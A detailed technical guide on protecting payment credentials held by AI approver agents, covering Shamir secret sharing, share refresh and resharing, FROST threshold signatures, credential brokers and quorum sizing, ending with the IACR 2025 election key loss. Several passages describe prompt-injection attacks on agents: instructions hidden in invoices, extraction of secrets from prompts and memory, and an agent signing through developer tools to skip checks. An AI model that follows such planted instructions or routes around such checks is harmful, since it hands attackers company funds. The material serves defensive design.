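| Approver | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 38 | 5 |
| 2 | 96 | 92 | 91 |
| 3 | 41 | 65 | 9 |
| 4 | 93 | 54 | 50 |
| 5 | 58 | 59 | 20 |

The new shares lie on 42 + 47x + 13x², so any three of them still give 42. An attacker who combines the old shares of approvers 1 and 3 with the new share of approver 5 gets 52 instead of 42. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) describes a similar case in which an attacker steals two shares one day and two the next but still can't assemble a key that needs three.

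No single approver should choose the added polynomial, because an attacker who knew it could update stolen shares to match. In the protocol, every approver picks its own random polynomial with a zero constant term and secretly sends each of the others the polynomial's value at that approver's position. Each approver adds all the values it receives to its share and erases the old share. A malicious approver could try to destroy the secret by using a nonzero constant term, but the Feldman check exposes this and the others leave its polynomial out.

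Herzberg and colleagues calculate that refreshing the shares of a five-year secret every week cuts the time an attacker has to collect enough of them from five years to one week. Their guarantee holds only if fewer than half of the holders are compromised in any one period, and a holder compromised during a refresh counts as compromised in the periods before and after it. The guarantee also requires holders to erase their old shares. This is easy to get wrong with agents, because a nightly backup or machine snapshot may keep every share the agent has ever had.

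The 1995 protocol also needs a common clock, so an attacker who slows some of the machines can disrupt it. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, removed that requirement. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel later found attacks on existing schemes that combine refreshing with verification, and published fixes. A company that needs refreshing should use a well-reviewed implementation rather than write its own from a description like this one.

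An approver's share of the secret still works after the approver leaves. Shamir wrote that deleting a share means making it inaccessible even to the person who held it, which a company can rarely confirm. If the remaining approvers refresh their shares without the departed approver, its old share becomes useless.

To bring in new approvers or change the threshold, the company reshares the secret. Suppose approvers 1, 3 and 5 reshare it to a new group. Each splits its own share among the new members, as if that share were a secret. Each new member multiplies the three pieces it receives by the weights 14, 23 and 61 and adds the results. The totals are shares of 42 on a new curve, and nobody sees 42 during the process. The old group must then erase its shares, because anyone who collects three of them could still rebuild the secret.

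In *CHURP*, Maram, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed an efficient resharing protocol for groups whose membership keeps changing. The protocol can also change the threshold. They built it for blockchains, and a proposal for the Oasis blockchain network would use it so that each key manager holds only a share. Resharing also helps when nobody can remove an attacker from a server that holds a share. *Communication-Optimal Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups* explains that refreshing the shares doesn't stop an attacker who controls a server's firmware, because the attacker reads each new share. The other servers have to move the secret to a group that excludes the compromised one.

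### Whoever reassembles the secret holds all of it

The most serious weakness of splitting a secret among agents appears when one of them rebuilds it for use. Suppose three approvers agree to a $5,000 payment and send their shares to the payer, which rebuilds the bank credential and makes the transfer. If the payer is compromised, it can keep a copy of the credential and empty the account that night without any further approval.

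The main example in Shamir's paper, a company that signs its cheques electronically, has the same weakness. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share. A signing device accepts any three cards, builds a temporary copy of the company's signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Shamir says the device needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secret between uses. But the mathematics doesn't force the device to destroy the key, and an attacker who tampers with it before the executives arrive can get the key.

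If one component has to reassemble a credential, the gate is a better choice than any agent, because an instruction hidden in an invoice can't make it keep a copy. After checking the approvals, the gate can rebuild the credential in memory, make the one payment and erase the credential. The gate is still a single point of failure while it holds the credential.

The company can also have the shares rebuild something less dangerous. Ente's *How Shamir's Secret Sharing Works* describes account recovery cards that hold shares of a separate secret instead of the account's recovery key. That secret is one layer of a longer recovery process, because Ente didn't want the cards to act as a permanent recovery key. Similarly, the company's shares could unlock a bank token that expires after an hour, if its bank offers one.

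Plain secret sharing works best for secrets the company rarely needs, such as the key to its encrypted backups or the sealed emergency keys for replacing the approvers. After each use, the company can replace the secret and split the new one. For a key that signs payments every day, threshold signatures are better because they let the holders sign together without rebuilding the key.

An auditor can't rely on product labels to tell designs that rebuild the key from those that don't. MetaMask's *Embedded Wallets' Shamir Secret Sharing Architecture* calls Shamir's scheme a basic form of multi-party computation, in which several parties compute with data that none of them reveals. The product it describes rebuilds the key, but the same page points readers to another design that never fully rebuilds it. The auditor should ask whether the whole key ever exists on one machine and, if so, which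 machine and for how long.

### Where a share should live

An approver's share should be kept in a separate process that the language model can call but can't read. Putting the share in the model's prompt or the agent's memory is convenient, but either one exposes it.

Approvers read text from strangers, and anything in a model's prompt can influence its output. *Can Your LLM Keep a Secret?* describes attacks on leading models in which planted instructions let an attacker infer properties of a hidden text from the output alone, even though the model never states the text. It concludes that current models have no mechanism to guarantee secrecy.

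Small leaks from every share can expose the secret. Perfect secrecy covers an attacker who has two whole shares and knows nothing about the other three, but not one who learns a little about all five. *Scale, Round, Break* (Boudgoust and Simkin, 2026) presents an attack that recovers the secret from a few bits of each share. The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the threshold, however long the shares are. The attacker needs particular bits, so a random leak isn't enough. But an approver that refuses to reveal its share and still answers questions about it, such as whether it is in the upper half of the range, could give those bits away.

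Shares can also leak without an attack. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2026) examined 17,022 add-on skills from a large public marketplace. Debug logging caused 73.5% of the vulnerabilities found. A developer prints a credential to check that the code works, and the agent framework copies the printed output into the model's context. Of the leaked credentials, 89.6% were immediately exploitable.

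Storing a share in an agent's memory is no safer. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) cites an attack, MEXTRA, that extracted private conversations from an agent's memory using only carefully written queries. Shared memory is worse because, as *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns, an attacker who breaks into it can read every agent's data at once. If all five approvers save their shares there, a single break-in gives the attacker everything needed to reconstruct the credential.

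When a separate process holds the approver's share, the approver's model reads the request and, if it approves, calls a function with the request's number. The process looks up the request, encrypts the share so that only the gate can read it, and sends it directly to the gate. The model gets back a short confirmation. An attacker who controls the model can make it approve a bad request, but that is only one of the three votes required, and the attacker can't take the share and use it later.

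Several recent systems handle whole credentials in this way. In the prototype *CapSeal* (2026), a broker holds the secret, and the agent can ask it to perform certain actions but never receives the secret. *SUDP* (2026) similarly delegates a single use of a secret. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a commercial vault, Corvic Security Vault, and agent code completed an authenticated call to an outside service without holding a reusable credential. The test covered only connectors in the researchers' own account, so it shows that the arrangement works but gives little evidence of how well it resists attack.

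Hardware can make a share still harder to copy, but Sambrook (2026) points out in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that it can't distinguish a request the operator wanted from one an attacker planted in something the agent read. Where the operator has committed to something in advance, Sambrook's design compares the request with a fingerprint of that commitment. It refers fully autonomous requests that have no such fingerprint to a person. An approver's share process could similarly release the share only for a payment whose amount and destination match the gate's record.

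The five processes also need separate machines and separate administrators, for the same reason as the approvers' signing keys.

### Recovering after a compromise

Suppose the company discovers that approver 2 has followed instructions hidden in an invoice. The steps below adapt the protocol that Herzberg and colleagues designed for servers, not agents.

1. Make the gate reject approver 2's share and votes, and pause any reassembly in progress.
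2. Work out what the attacker may have. Count the shares exposed since the last refresh, including those of other approvers that read the same invoice. Check whether the attacker could have reached the machine where the gate rebuilds the credential.
3. Rebuild approver 2's machine from trusted software and clear its memory. Herzberg and colleagues assume that a reboot removes the attacker, but the AgentWorm attack survived restarts.
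4. Give approver 2 new keys for communicating with the others. An attacker who kept the old ones could impersonate it and receive its next share.
5. Restore approver 2's share if it was lost or altered, then refresh all five shares and erase the old ones, including any in backups.

To restore approver 2's share, three of the other approvers add random polynomials that equal zero at *x* = 2 to their own shares, then send it the results. If they sent their shares unmasked, approver 2 could compute the secret. The masked curve still passes through approver 2's correct share at *x* = 2, but its height at *x* = 0 is random, so approver 2 learns only its own share.

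The company may not notice that an attacker has altered a share until it needs that share. Herzberg and colleagues therefore have every holder keep the disguised values of all the current shares. The holders compare these values at each refresh, and the majority decides which are correct. Finding out who leaked a share is harder. Dey, Hajra and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Public Tracing* that classical schemes provide no way to hold corrupt holders accountable for selling their shares. Newer traceable schemes are meant to fix this.

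Refreshing the shares is enough if the attacker has fewer than three shares from the same period, has never had access to the whole credential, and no longer controls the approver. If the company can't be sure that the attacker has lost control of approver 2, it should reshare the secret to a group that excludes that approver.

If the attacker may have three matching shares or may have seen the whole credential, the company has to replace the credential itself. Refreshing the shares would not help, because the new shares would rebuild the same secret the attacker may already know. The company should first cancel the old credential at the bank, even if that stops payments for a few hours, and then create and split a new one. Some damage will remain because, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues put it, revoking a leaked credential does not "unleak" it.

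When in doubt, the company should replace the secret if that is easy, as it usually is for passwords and access tokens. Herzberg and colleagues developed refreshing for secrets that are hard or impossible to change, such as a certification authority's signing key, medical records or the formula for Coca-Cola.

### Evidence from systems of language-model agents

No published system seems to give shares of a secret to language-model agents, though one may exist. The mathematics doesn't depend on who holds the shares, so the guarantees above apply to agents as well. Evidence is missing on how often agents leak shares in practice, whether the recovery steps work under attack, and how much delay these measures add.

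Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that agents use verifiable secret sharing to reveal information gradually, but say it is unclear how to apply such methods to agents that communicate in free-form language. Keeping shares in separate processes avoids part of this difficulty, because the processes exchange fixed messages and the models never handle the shares. The models still have to decide in free-form language whether to approve.

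Some published work comes close to splitting a secret among agents. *Threshold-Protected Searchable Sharing* (2025) uses Shamir's scheme when several organisations let a language model search their combined documents, but the organisations hold the shares, not agents. In *AgentCrypt* (2025), agents pass along encrypted data that only the receiving agent can decrypt. For example, one agent can request a customer's credit score through three others that can't read it. However, the receiving agent still gets all of the data.

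*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a threshold rule with three named parties, each with a complete key of its own. It ran 1,000 events in each of seven scenarios, including too few signatures, a forged signature and one party's key counted twice. The check for duplicate signers caught the repeated key. Tests like these help find bugs in a gate, but they don't include attempts to deceive the people or agents who hold the keys.

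The example closest to real-world use is in cryptocurrency, where agents increasingly control wallets. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes custody systems that split a wallet's key into several shares and produce an ordinary signature without ever reassembling the key. The agent requests the signature, and the custody system holds the shares.

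## Using a split key without putting it back together

Several approvers can sign a payment instruction together without revealing their shares of the signing key. Each approver computes a partial signature from its share, and the partial signatures combine into the signature that the whole key would have produced. Cryptographers call the result a threshold signature. If a compromised payer copies the signature, the copy is valid only for that one instruction, which the bank can reject as a duplicate.

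Threshold signatures help only where a service checks signatures. Most web services instead check a bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever presents it. The company therefore needs another way to protect its bearer tokens.

### Creating a key that nobody has seen

The dealer in the previous section briefly knew the secret before splitting it. A new signing key needs no dealer, because any random number can serve as the private key. In distributed key generation, each approver picks a random number, splits it among all five approvers with Shamir's method, and publishes the disguised coefficients that let the others check their pieces. Each approver then adds up the five pieces it received. The totals are shares of the private key, which is the sum of the five random numbers and which nobody computes.

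Suppose the approvers pick 10, 25, 60, 33 and 11. These add up to 139, which is 42 modulo 97, so the group's private key is 42. The disguised versions of the five numbers, which are powers of 16 modulo 389, are 216, 142, 180, 290 and 344. Anyone can multiply them to get the group's public key, 25. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work out the private key from the public key.

An approver that publishes last could choose its value to cancel out the others. Sound protocols prevent this by making each approver prove that it knows the number from which its published value was computed.

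Distributed key generation can't produce a credential that somebody else issues. If the bank sends the company a ready-made token, whoever receives it sees all of it.

### Signing in two rounds

FROST is a threshold signature protocol that needs only two rounds of messages. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591; Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it. The document comes from an internet cryptography research group and is informational, not an official internet standard.

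FROST produces Schnorr signatures. An ordinary signer with private key *s* picks a random one-time number *r*, called a nonce, and publishes *R*, a value computed from *r* that conceals it. The signer hashes *R*, the public key and the message to get a number *c*, called the challenge, and computes *z* = *r* + *cs*. The signature is the pair (*R*, *z*), which anyone with the public key can check. The nonce hides the private key, since *z* alone is consistent with any value of *s*.

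FROST spreads this calculation over *k* approvers and a coordinator, a program that passes messages between them. The gate can act as coordinator.

1. Each approver picks two secret nonces, *d* and *e*, and sends their disguised forms to the coordinator. This step doesn't depend on the message, so the approvers can do it in advance.
2. The coordinator sends each approver the message and the full list of disguised nonces. From these, each approver computes *R*, the challenge *c*, and a binding factor *ρ* for every approver in the group.
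3. Approver *i* computes its partial signature, zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢρᵢ + λᵢsᵢc, and deletes its nonces. Here sᵢ is its share and λᵢ is the same weight that it would have had in rebuilding the secret.
4. The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get *z* and checks the result against the group's public key.

In the running example, approvers 1, 3 and 5 hold shares 64, 41 and 58, with weights 14, 23 and 61. The nonces and hash results below are invented, and the challenge is 10. All sums are modulo 97.

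| Approver | Weight × share | Nonces *d* and *e* | Binding factor | Partial signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 11 and 6 | 4 | 11 + 6 × 4 + 23 × 10 = 71 |
| 3 | 70 | 29 and 8 | 7 | 29 + 8 × 7 + 70 × 10 = 9 |
| 5 | 46 | 50 and 3 | 9 | 50 + 3 × 9 + 46 × 10 = 52 |

The partial signatures add up to 35. The combined nonce is 3, so *R* is 16³ = 206. To check the signature, the bank computes 16³⁵ and 206 × 25¹⁰ modulo 389. Both are 330, so the bank accepts the signature without anyone having computed the full key, 42.

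The binding factor ties each approver's nonces to one message and one list of participants. Without it, an attacker who opened many signing sessions at once could combine the replies into a signature on a message that nobody had approved. Earlier Schnorr threshold schemes were vulnerable to this attack.

The bank sees an ordinary signature. One version of FROST produces signatures that existing software for Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, will accept.

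### Why a nonce must never be used twice

In the example, a nonce of 3 and a challenge of 10 gave *z* = 35. If the group signed another message with the same nonce and a challenge of 11, *z* would be 77. Subtracting 35 from 77 gives 42, the private key.

A FROST approver computes each partial signature from three secrets: its two nonces and its share. If it uses the same nonces in three sessions, an attacker gets three equations and can solve for the share. An attacker who already holds two other shares then has the whole key.

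Software often calculates the nonce from the key and the message to avoid relying on weak random numbers. This is safe when there is only one signer, but it is disastrous in a group because a compromised approver can ask to sign the same message again and change its own nonces. The challenge then changes while the honest approver's nonces stay the same. Connolly and colleagues require 32 bytes of fresh randomness for every nonce, hashed together with the approver's share in case the random number generator is weak.

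Operators routinely copy an agent's machine or restore it from a snapshot. This is risky because a copy or snapshot made between the two rounds may bring back nonces that the approver deleted after signing. The signing process should keep its nonces out of snapshots and discard any unused ones when it restarts.

### What a bad signer or coordinator can do

FROST's security proof shows that an attacker who controls the coordinator and up to *k* − 1 approvers can't forge a signature. The attacker can still prevent one from being produced, since a single wrong partial signature makes the combined signature invalid. The coordinator can check each partial signature separately, drop the approver that sent the bad one, and start again with another. It needs a timeout to catch approvers that don't reply. ROAST, a protocol built around FROST, is designed to finish even when some signers misbehave.

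A large quantum computer could break FROST by calculating the private key from the public one. Ordinary Schnorr signatures have the same weakness.

The coordinator also chooses the message to be signed, which matters more for agents. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate what they sign so that they do not become signing oracles, which sign whatever they receive. In the example company, each approver's signing process should compare the message with the payment its model approved and refuse to sign if they differ.

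### Decrypting without the whole key

A group can decrypt in a similar way. Suppose the company encrypts the number 7 under the group's public key, 25. In ElGamal encryption, the sender picks a random number, say 5, and sends two values modulo 389: 16⁵ = 221 and 7 × 25⁵ = 16. Each approver raises 221 to the power of its weight times its share. Approvers 1, 3 and 5 get 85, 303 and 223, whose product modulo 389 is 169. Dividing 16 by 169 modulo 389 gives 7.

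The company could protect its backups this way by encrypting each file with a separate key, then encrypting that key with the group's public key. Three approvers could then open one file without exposing the others, whereas rebuilding a single backup key would expose them all. The machine that combines the approvers' results still has access to the file, so this method protects the group's split key but not data the group has agreed to release.

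### Four ways to build the lock

The approvers can also keep complete, separate keys. In a multisignature (multisig) arrangement, the resource has a list of the approvers' public keys and counts valid signatures from different approvers. The checker in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* worked this way.

Multisig leaves better evidence than a threshold signature because each signature is tied to one key, so an investigator can see which approvers authorised a theft. *FedPoP* (2025), a paper on proving who took part in training a shared model, notes that a threshold signature hides the signers' identities from whoever verifies it. To make up for this, the gate can have each approver also sign its vote with its own key, but the evidence then depends on the gate's log staying intact.

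When the secret is an ordinary API token, the approvers can use multi-party computation to produce the encrypted web request that carries it. Common web encryption hides a message by combining each bit with a bit of a secret keystream. If the approvers hold shares of both the token and the connection's encryption key, they can compute shares of the keystream, combine them with their shares of the token, and assemble only the encrypted result. No approver may know the whole encryption key, because anyone who did could decrypt the request and read the token. The standard cipher, AES, requires thousands of small joint calculations for every 16 bytes, which makes this approach slow and hard to build correctly, but the service receiving the request needs no changes.

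A broker is much simpler. It is a program that holds the whole credential, preferably in secure hardware, and uses it for one request when *k* approvers agree.

| Lock | What a thief must compromise | Can the company tell who approved? | Added delay | Do existing services accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold signature | *k* shares | Only from separate records | Two rounds of messages, one of them possible in advance | Yes, if they check a compatible signature |
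| Multisig | *k* keys, or the program that counts signatures | Yes, from the signatures | One message from each approver | Many blockchains do, but few web services |
| Multi-party computation | Enough parties to rebuild the token | Only from separate records | Usually the longest of the four | In principle, since the request looks ordinary |
| Broker | The broker, or *k* approvers | Yes, if approvers sign separately | One message from each approver, plus the broker's checks | Yes |

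A language model typically takes seconds to read an invoice, so signing time will rarely matter. The type of credentials the service accepts matters more. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. Of these, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a protocol for granting limited access. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on API keys that several agents share.

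The example company will probably need more than one approval mechanism. Its production servers can require a threshold signature on new code, since the company controls what those servers check. If the bank accepts only a token, the gate has to act as a broker. The approvers can send the gate separate signatures, which lets the company enforce a multisig rule even though the token doesn't support one.

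### Hardening a broker

The broker brings back the single point of failure that splitting the key removed. An attacker who controls the broker needs no approvals, so most of the effort should go into making it small, hard to break into and unable to act on instructions in text.

Secure hardware can keep a signing key from leaving the device, but an attacker doesn't need to copy the key if an agent will have the hardware sign on request. Sambrook tested this with the key in hardware and the other checks switched off, and planted instructions got the wrong document signed in 22.2% of 72 trials.

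The full system, which added several checks in front of the hardware, blocked all 144 attacks. Its most reliable check is the fingerprint comparison from the previous section, because the operator registers the fingerprint before the agent reads any outside content and the agent has no tool for changing it.

A language model that judged whether each request matched the user's intent was much less reliable. It stopped all 60 attempts when an attacker replaced *contract.txt* with an unrelated file, *appendix_b.txt*, but approved all 60 when the substitute had the plausible name *contract_v2_final_approved.txt*. The system can still stop attacks that the judge approves, because it sends any request without a registered fingerprint to a person. The result of zero successful attacks in those cases therefore assumes that the person refuses.

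A bearer token is harder to protect than a signing key. Hardware can sign without revealing a key, but a token has to appear in the request, so the broker's memory contains it at least briefly. The company can run the broker in an enclave, a part of the processor designed to hide its memory even from the machine's administrator. The company can also store the token encrypted under the approvers' threshold key. Then a thief who copies the broker's disk can't read the token, and one who breaks into the broker has to wait for an approved payment to read it from memory.

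If the bank offers short-lived tokens, the broker should request a new one for each payment. Some services can also use DPoP to tie a token to a key that the client holds, so that a stolen token fails without the key.

The broker should build the request from the approved amount and account instead of forwarding text from the payer. It should also set the destination address. In Ganesan's design, trusted software reads the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't choose which site a signature is for. If an injected instruction led the model to "confirm the payment" at an attacker's site, there would be no key for that site.

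Finally, there must be no way around the broker. Sambrook warns that if ordinary developer tools can also use a key behind the checks, on a machine where the agent can run commands, the agent can sign through those tools and skip the checks. Human tools and agents need separate keys. For the bank token, the company should cancel every older copy and, if the bank allows it, accept payment requests only from the broker's network address.

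### Designs for agents in 2025 and 2026

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, would give each agent a separate hardware-bound key for every service. A person signs a mandate that limits what the agent may do with the key and for how long. The person also approves each high-risk action on their own device, and that approval can't be reused for another action. In the 2025 Nx incident, thieves collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, where any local program could read them. They would presumably have found much less if such a system had been in place.

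The design has no full implementation or measurements yet. It also relies on a single human approver rather than a quorum, though a service could require more than one signed approval. On a laptop, an attacker with administrator access can defeat the check that identifies which program requested a signature.

In March 2026, *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) described a protocol that records who authorised an agent's task and how the task passed from agent to agent. The next version was to let any M of N people use a threshold signature to authorise a task jointly. By October, the protocol's new draft, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), listed such signatures only as a possible addition in a future version. For now, each person's approval is a separate signed record that refers to the one before.

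The October draft also forbids services from using these records to decide whether to allow an action. A reviewer had argued that running a second access control system beside the main one would create another way to attack it. The records are therefore evidence for auditors, and a company that wants a quorum has to enforce it elsewhere. Dalugoda acknowledges that the records do not show whether a second person joined an approval or a new approval replaced the old one, because the same link is used for both.

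Split keys are most developed in cryptocurrency wallets. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* traces how multisig wallets grew from simple signature counts into programs with time locks, spending limits and separate roles for signers. It lists threshold signing as one way for agents to hold funds, along with secure hardware and keys that users keep themselves.

The survey divides an agent's transaction into six stages: observing, reasoning, planning, authorising, executing and verifying. A split key protects the signing, which is part of the executing stage. An attacker who plants false information at the observing stage can still get a properly signed transfer to the wrong account, unless a spending limit or some other check stops it before the signature.

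### What a valid group signature leaves open

A threshold signature on a payment proves that *k* shares were used to sign a particular string of bytes, but the approvers may have meant to approve something else. In the Bybit theft of 2025, for example, authorised signers approved a transaction that their screens misrepresented.

Two programs can also read the same bytes differently. Suppose a payment request contains the amount twice, first as $100 and then as $90,000. The approvers' software might read the first value and the bank's the second, so three approvers could validly sign a payment that none of them saw. Dalugoda's draft guards its own records against this by rejecting duplicate fields before any software can silently discard one. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) requires a canonical encoding,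 which gives each request exactly one valid form. The approvers' software should reject any other form and display the payment from the same bytes that it will sign.

An approver who sees only a hash, a short fingerprint of the request, can't tell where the money is going. The signing process should therefore receive the full request and compute the hash itself.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also distinguish evidence of who an agent is, evidence that a request satisfies the rules, and evidence of what ran. A valid signature can support the first two without proving the third, since a compromised gate could check one request and send another. Reid and colleagues similarly point out that a signature on a log shows that a participant stood by the record, not that the recorded action happened. To find out what the bank did, the company has to compare the signed request with the bank's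 statement.

The two would also match if a poisoned invoice had persuaded the approvers to sign, so this comparison cannot reveal bad judgement.

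## Choosing how many approvers there are and how many must agree

The company has five approvers, and every example so far has required three of them to agree. The right number depends on how many approvers an attacker might control at once and how many refusals of legitimate requests the company can tolerate.

### The limits on *k*

Suppose at most *f* of the *n* approvers are compromised. They may all approve a forged invoice, so *f* approvals must not be enough to pay it. Safety therefore requires *k* > *f*, where *k* is the number of approvals needed. Compromised approvers may also refuse a real invoice or never reply, so the other *n* − *f* approvers must be able to reach the threshold alone. Liveness therefore requires *n* − *f* ≥ *k*.

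A threshold that satisfies both rules exists only if *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1. To withstand one compromised approver, the company needs three approvers and a threshold of two. To withstand two, it needs five approvers and a threshold of three.

Honest approvers that are offline reduce the number of available approvals, just as compromised approvers that refuse do. If two of the five are compromised and refuse everything, payments stall as soon as one honest approver's machine restarts. If *c* honest approvers may be down at once, the liveness rule becomes *n* − *f* − *c* ≥ *k*.

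The safety rule also works only if silence counts as a refusal. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes an attack on systems that approve a request when its time limit expires. The attacker submits a dangerous request on a Friday with a two-hour limit, and the system approves it before anyone reviews it on Monday.

The hardest part is choosing *f*, because an attack on one agent can spread to others that trust it. Chu warns that in the worst case it can spread to the whole network. If an attack can reach all five approvers, no threshold will help. A designer should set *f* to the number of approvers a single successful attack could reach. If two approvers share an administrator, *f* = 1 is too low, because one stolen password compromises both.

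### Allowing for honest mistakes

With *k* = *f* + 1, every authorised payment has at least one honest approval, but the honest approver may have misread the invoice. A company that wants at least *m* honest approvals should set *k* = *f* + *m*, since at most *f* of the approvals can come from compromised approvers. The liveness rule requires *n* ≥ 2*f* + *m*. To get two honest approvals despite one compromised approver, the company needs at least four approvers, three of whom must agree.

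Three of five meets that requirement with one approver to spare. The same design guarantees only one honest approval if two approvers are compromised.

Requiring one more approval makes a large difference. Suppose an attacker controls one approver, and each honest approver has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a forged invoice. If two of three approvers must agree, the attacker needs at least one of the two honest approvers to make that mistake, which happens 9.8% of the time. If three of five must agree, the attacker needs at least two of the four honest approvers to make it, and the chance falls to 1.4%. If four of five must agree, the chance is about 0.05%.

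### When a system needs 3*f* + 1

Work on distributed computing often gives a stricter rule, *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) traces to Lamport's 1982 paper on Byzantine faults. This rule applies to a harder problem, in which several machines keep copies of a shared history and must agree on it, even though some may send false messages and the others can't tell a slow machine from one that will never reply.

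The company would face this problem if it replaced its gate with three copies, each tracking how much remains of the $2,000 that the payer can spend in a day without a vote. Suppose $1,000 remains and two payments of $950 arrive together. Copy A receives one payment first and votes for it, while copy B receives the other first and votes for that one. If two votes are enough and copy C is compromised, C can vote for both payments. Both then go through, and the company spends $1,900 when only $1,000 of the allowance remained.

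An honest copy would never vote for both payments, so the cure is to make every two quorums share at least one honest copy. Two quorums of size *q* have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common. At most *f* of those are compromised, so the overlap must be larger than *f*:

2*q* − *n* > *f*.

A quorum must also be reachable when *f* copies don't respond, so *q* can be at most *n* − *f*. Substituting *q* = *n* − *f* into the inequality gives *n* > 3*f*, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. With exactly 3*f* + 1 copies, each quorum needs 2*f* + 1. For *f* = 1, that means four copies and quorums of three. Any two such quorums share at least two copies, at most one of which can be compromised.

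A single honest gate avoids the problem because it keeps the only history. It handles the two $950 payments one after the other, pays the first, and sends the second to the approvers. A compromised approver can lie to other parties, but it can't create a second, conflicting history at the gate. The gate only needs to count valid signatures from different approvers on the same request, so 2*f* + 1 approvers are enough. But the company then depends on one gate being honest and running.

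The stricter rule may apply again without anyone noticing if the bank accepts the approvers' threshold signature directly and no gate keeps a record. Suppose approver 3 is compromised. Approvers 1, 2 and 3 could sign a payment of an invoice to one account, while approvers 3, 4 and 5 sign a payment of the same invoice to another. Both signatures would be valid. The company could prevent this with a gate that records paid invoices, or by requiring four of the five approvers to sign and having approvers keep a record of what they have signed.

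Patel and colleagues use 2*f* + 1 agents for a different reason. They treat a model's errors as crash faults, "incorrect but not adversarial". An approver that follows planted instructions doesn't fit that description, but 2*f* + 1 is still enough for signed votes because an honest gate counts them.

### The odds when approvers fail independently

The inequalities give the number of failures a design can withstand, but not how often more than that will occur. To estimate this, suppose each forged invoice has a 5% chance of compromising each approver, independently of the others. Under three of five, the attacker needs at least three:

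- Exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.1128%
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.0030%
- All five: 0.05⁵ = 0.00003%

The total is about 0.12%, or one forged invoice in 860. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four approvers out of five.

The same calculation applies to liveness. If each approver wrongly refuses 10% of good requests, a three-of-five rule blocks a good request only when at least three approvers refuse it, which happens about 0.9% of the time. A five-of-five rule blocks it whenever anyone refuses, which is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41% of the time.

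| Rule | Compromised approvers it withstands for safety | For liveness | Forged invoices authorised | Good requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring two of three approvers to agree authorises fewer forged invoices and blocks fewer good requests than using a single approver, and three of five improves both rates further. Four of seven would continue the trend, with 0.02% of forged invoices authorised and 0.3% of good requests blocked. Raising the threshold without adding approvers improves the first rate but worsens the second. Four of five authorises only 0.003% of forged invoices but blocks 8% of good requests.

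If the company makes 200 legitimate requests a month, requiring three of five approvers to agree blocks about two of them, and requiring four of five blocks about 16. Three of five is the sensible choice for the actions in its inventory that need a quorum, especially since the most dangerous of those actions also need a manager's approval.

All these figures assume that the approvers make errors independently, which is generous when all five read the same invoice. If any text that fools one approver fools them all, every rule in the table authorises 5% of forged invoices. Patel and colleagues justify the assumption by giving each model call a different random seed and sampling temperature. Those settings vary a model's chance errors but offer little protection against text written to deceive it.

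An attacker can also improve the odds by trying repeatedly. If each of 100 forged invoices had an independent 0.12% chance of being paid, at least one would be paid about 11% of the time.

Voting also helps only if approvers are right more often than wrong. If an attack fooled each approver 60% of the time, at least three of five would authorise the forged invoice 68% of the time, so the company would be safer with one approver. Adaptive attacks succeeded that often against some of the browser agents that Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested.

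### The election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) split the decryption key for its 2025 election among three trustees, and nobody could read the result without all three parts. Members voted for three directors and four officers, according to a BBC report that SoylentNews reposted. They used Helios, an open-source system that encrypts each vote.

One trustee lost his share of the decryption key. On 21 November, IACR (2025) called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and announced that the result was unrecoverable and the election void.

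Helios builds its key much as the company's approvers built theirs, by combining a secret number from each trustee, but it skips the step in which the trustees split those numbers among themselves. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira had already pointed out in *REACTIVE* in 2024 that such a key is "even more fragile" than one that a single party holds. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, a result that depends on one trustee will be unreadable 2% of the time. Requiring all three trustees raises that to 5.9%, while requiring any two of the three lowers it to 0.12%.

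IACR required all three parts so that no two trustees could conspire to read individual votes. heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. That ranking is defensible, since IACR could rerun an election but could not make exposed votes secret again. However, the rule also meant that one careless trustee could prevent the votes from being decrypted.

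IACR opened a new election the same day, with the same candidates, to run until 20 December. It replaced the trustee, who had resigned, and promised a written procedure for the trustees to follow. It also said it would move to a threshold of two of three, so any two trustees can now decrypt the votes.

A small group can get the same threshold without new software. Benaloh and colleagues suggest that three trustees sit around a table and each give a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then holds two of the three keys, so any two trustees have all three between them.

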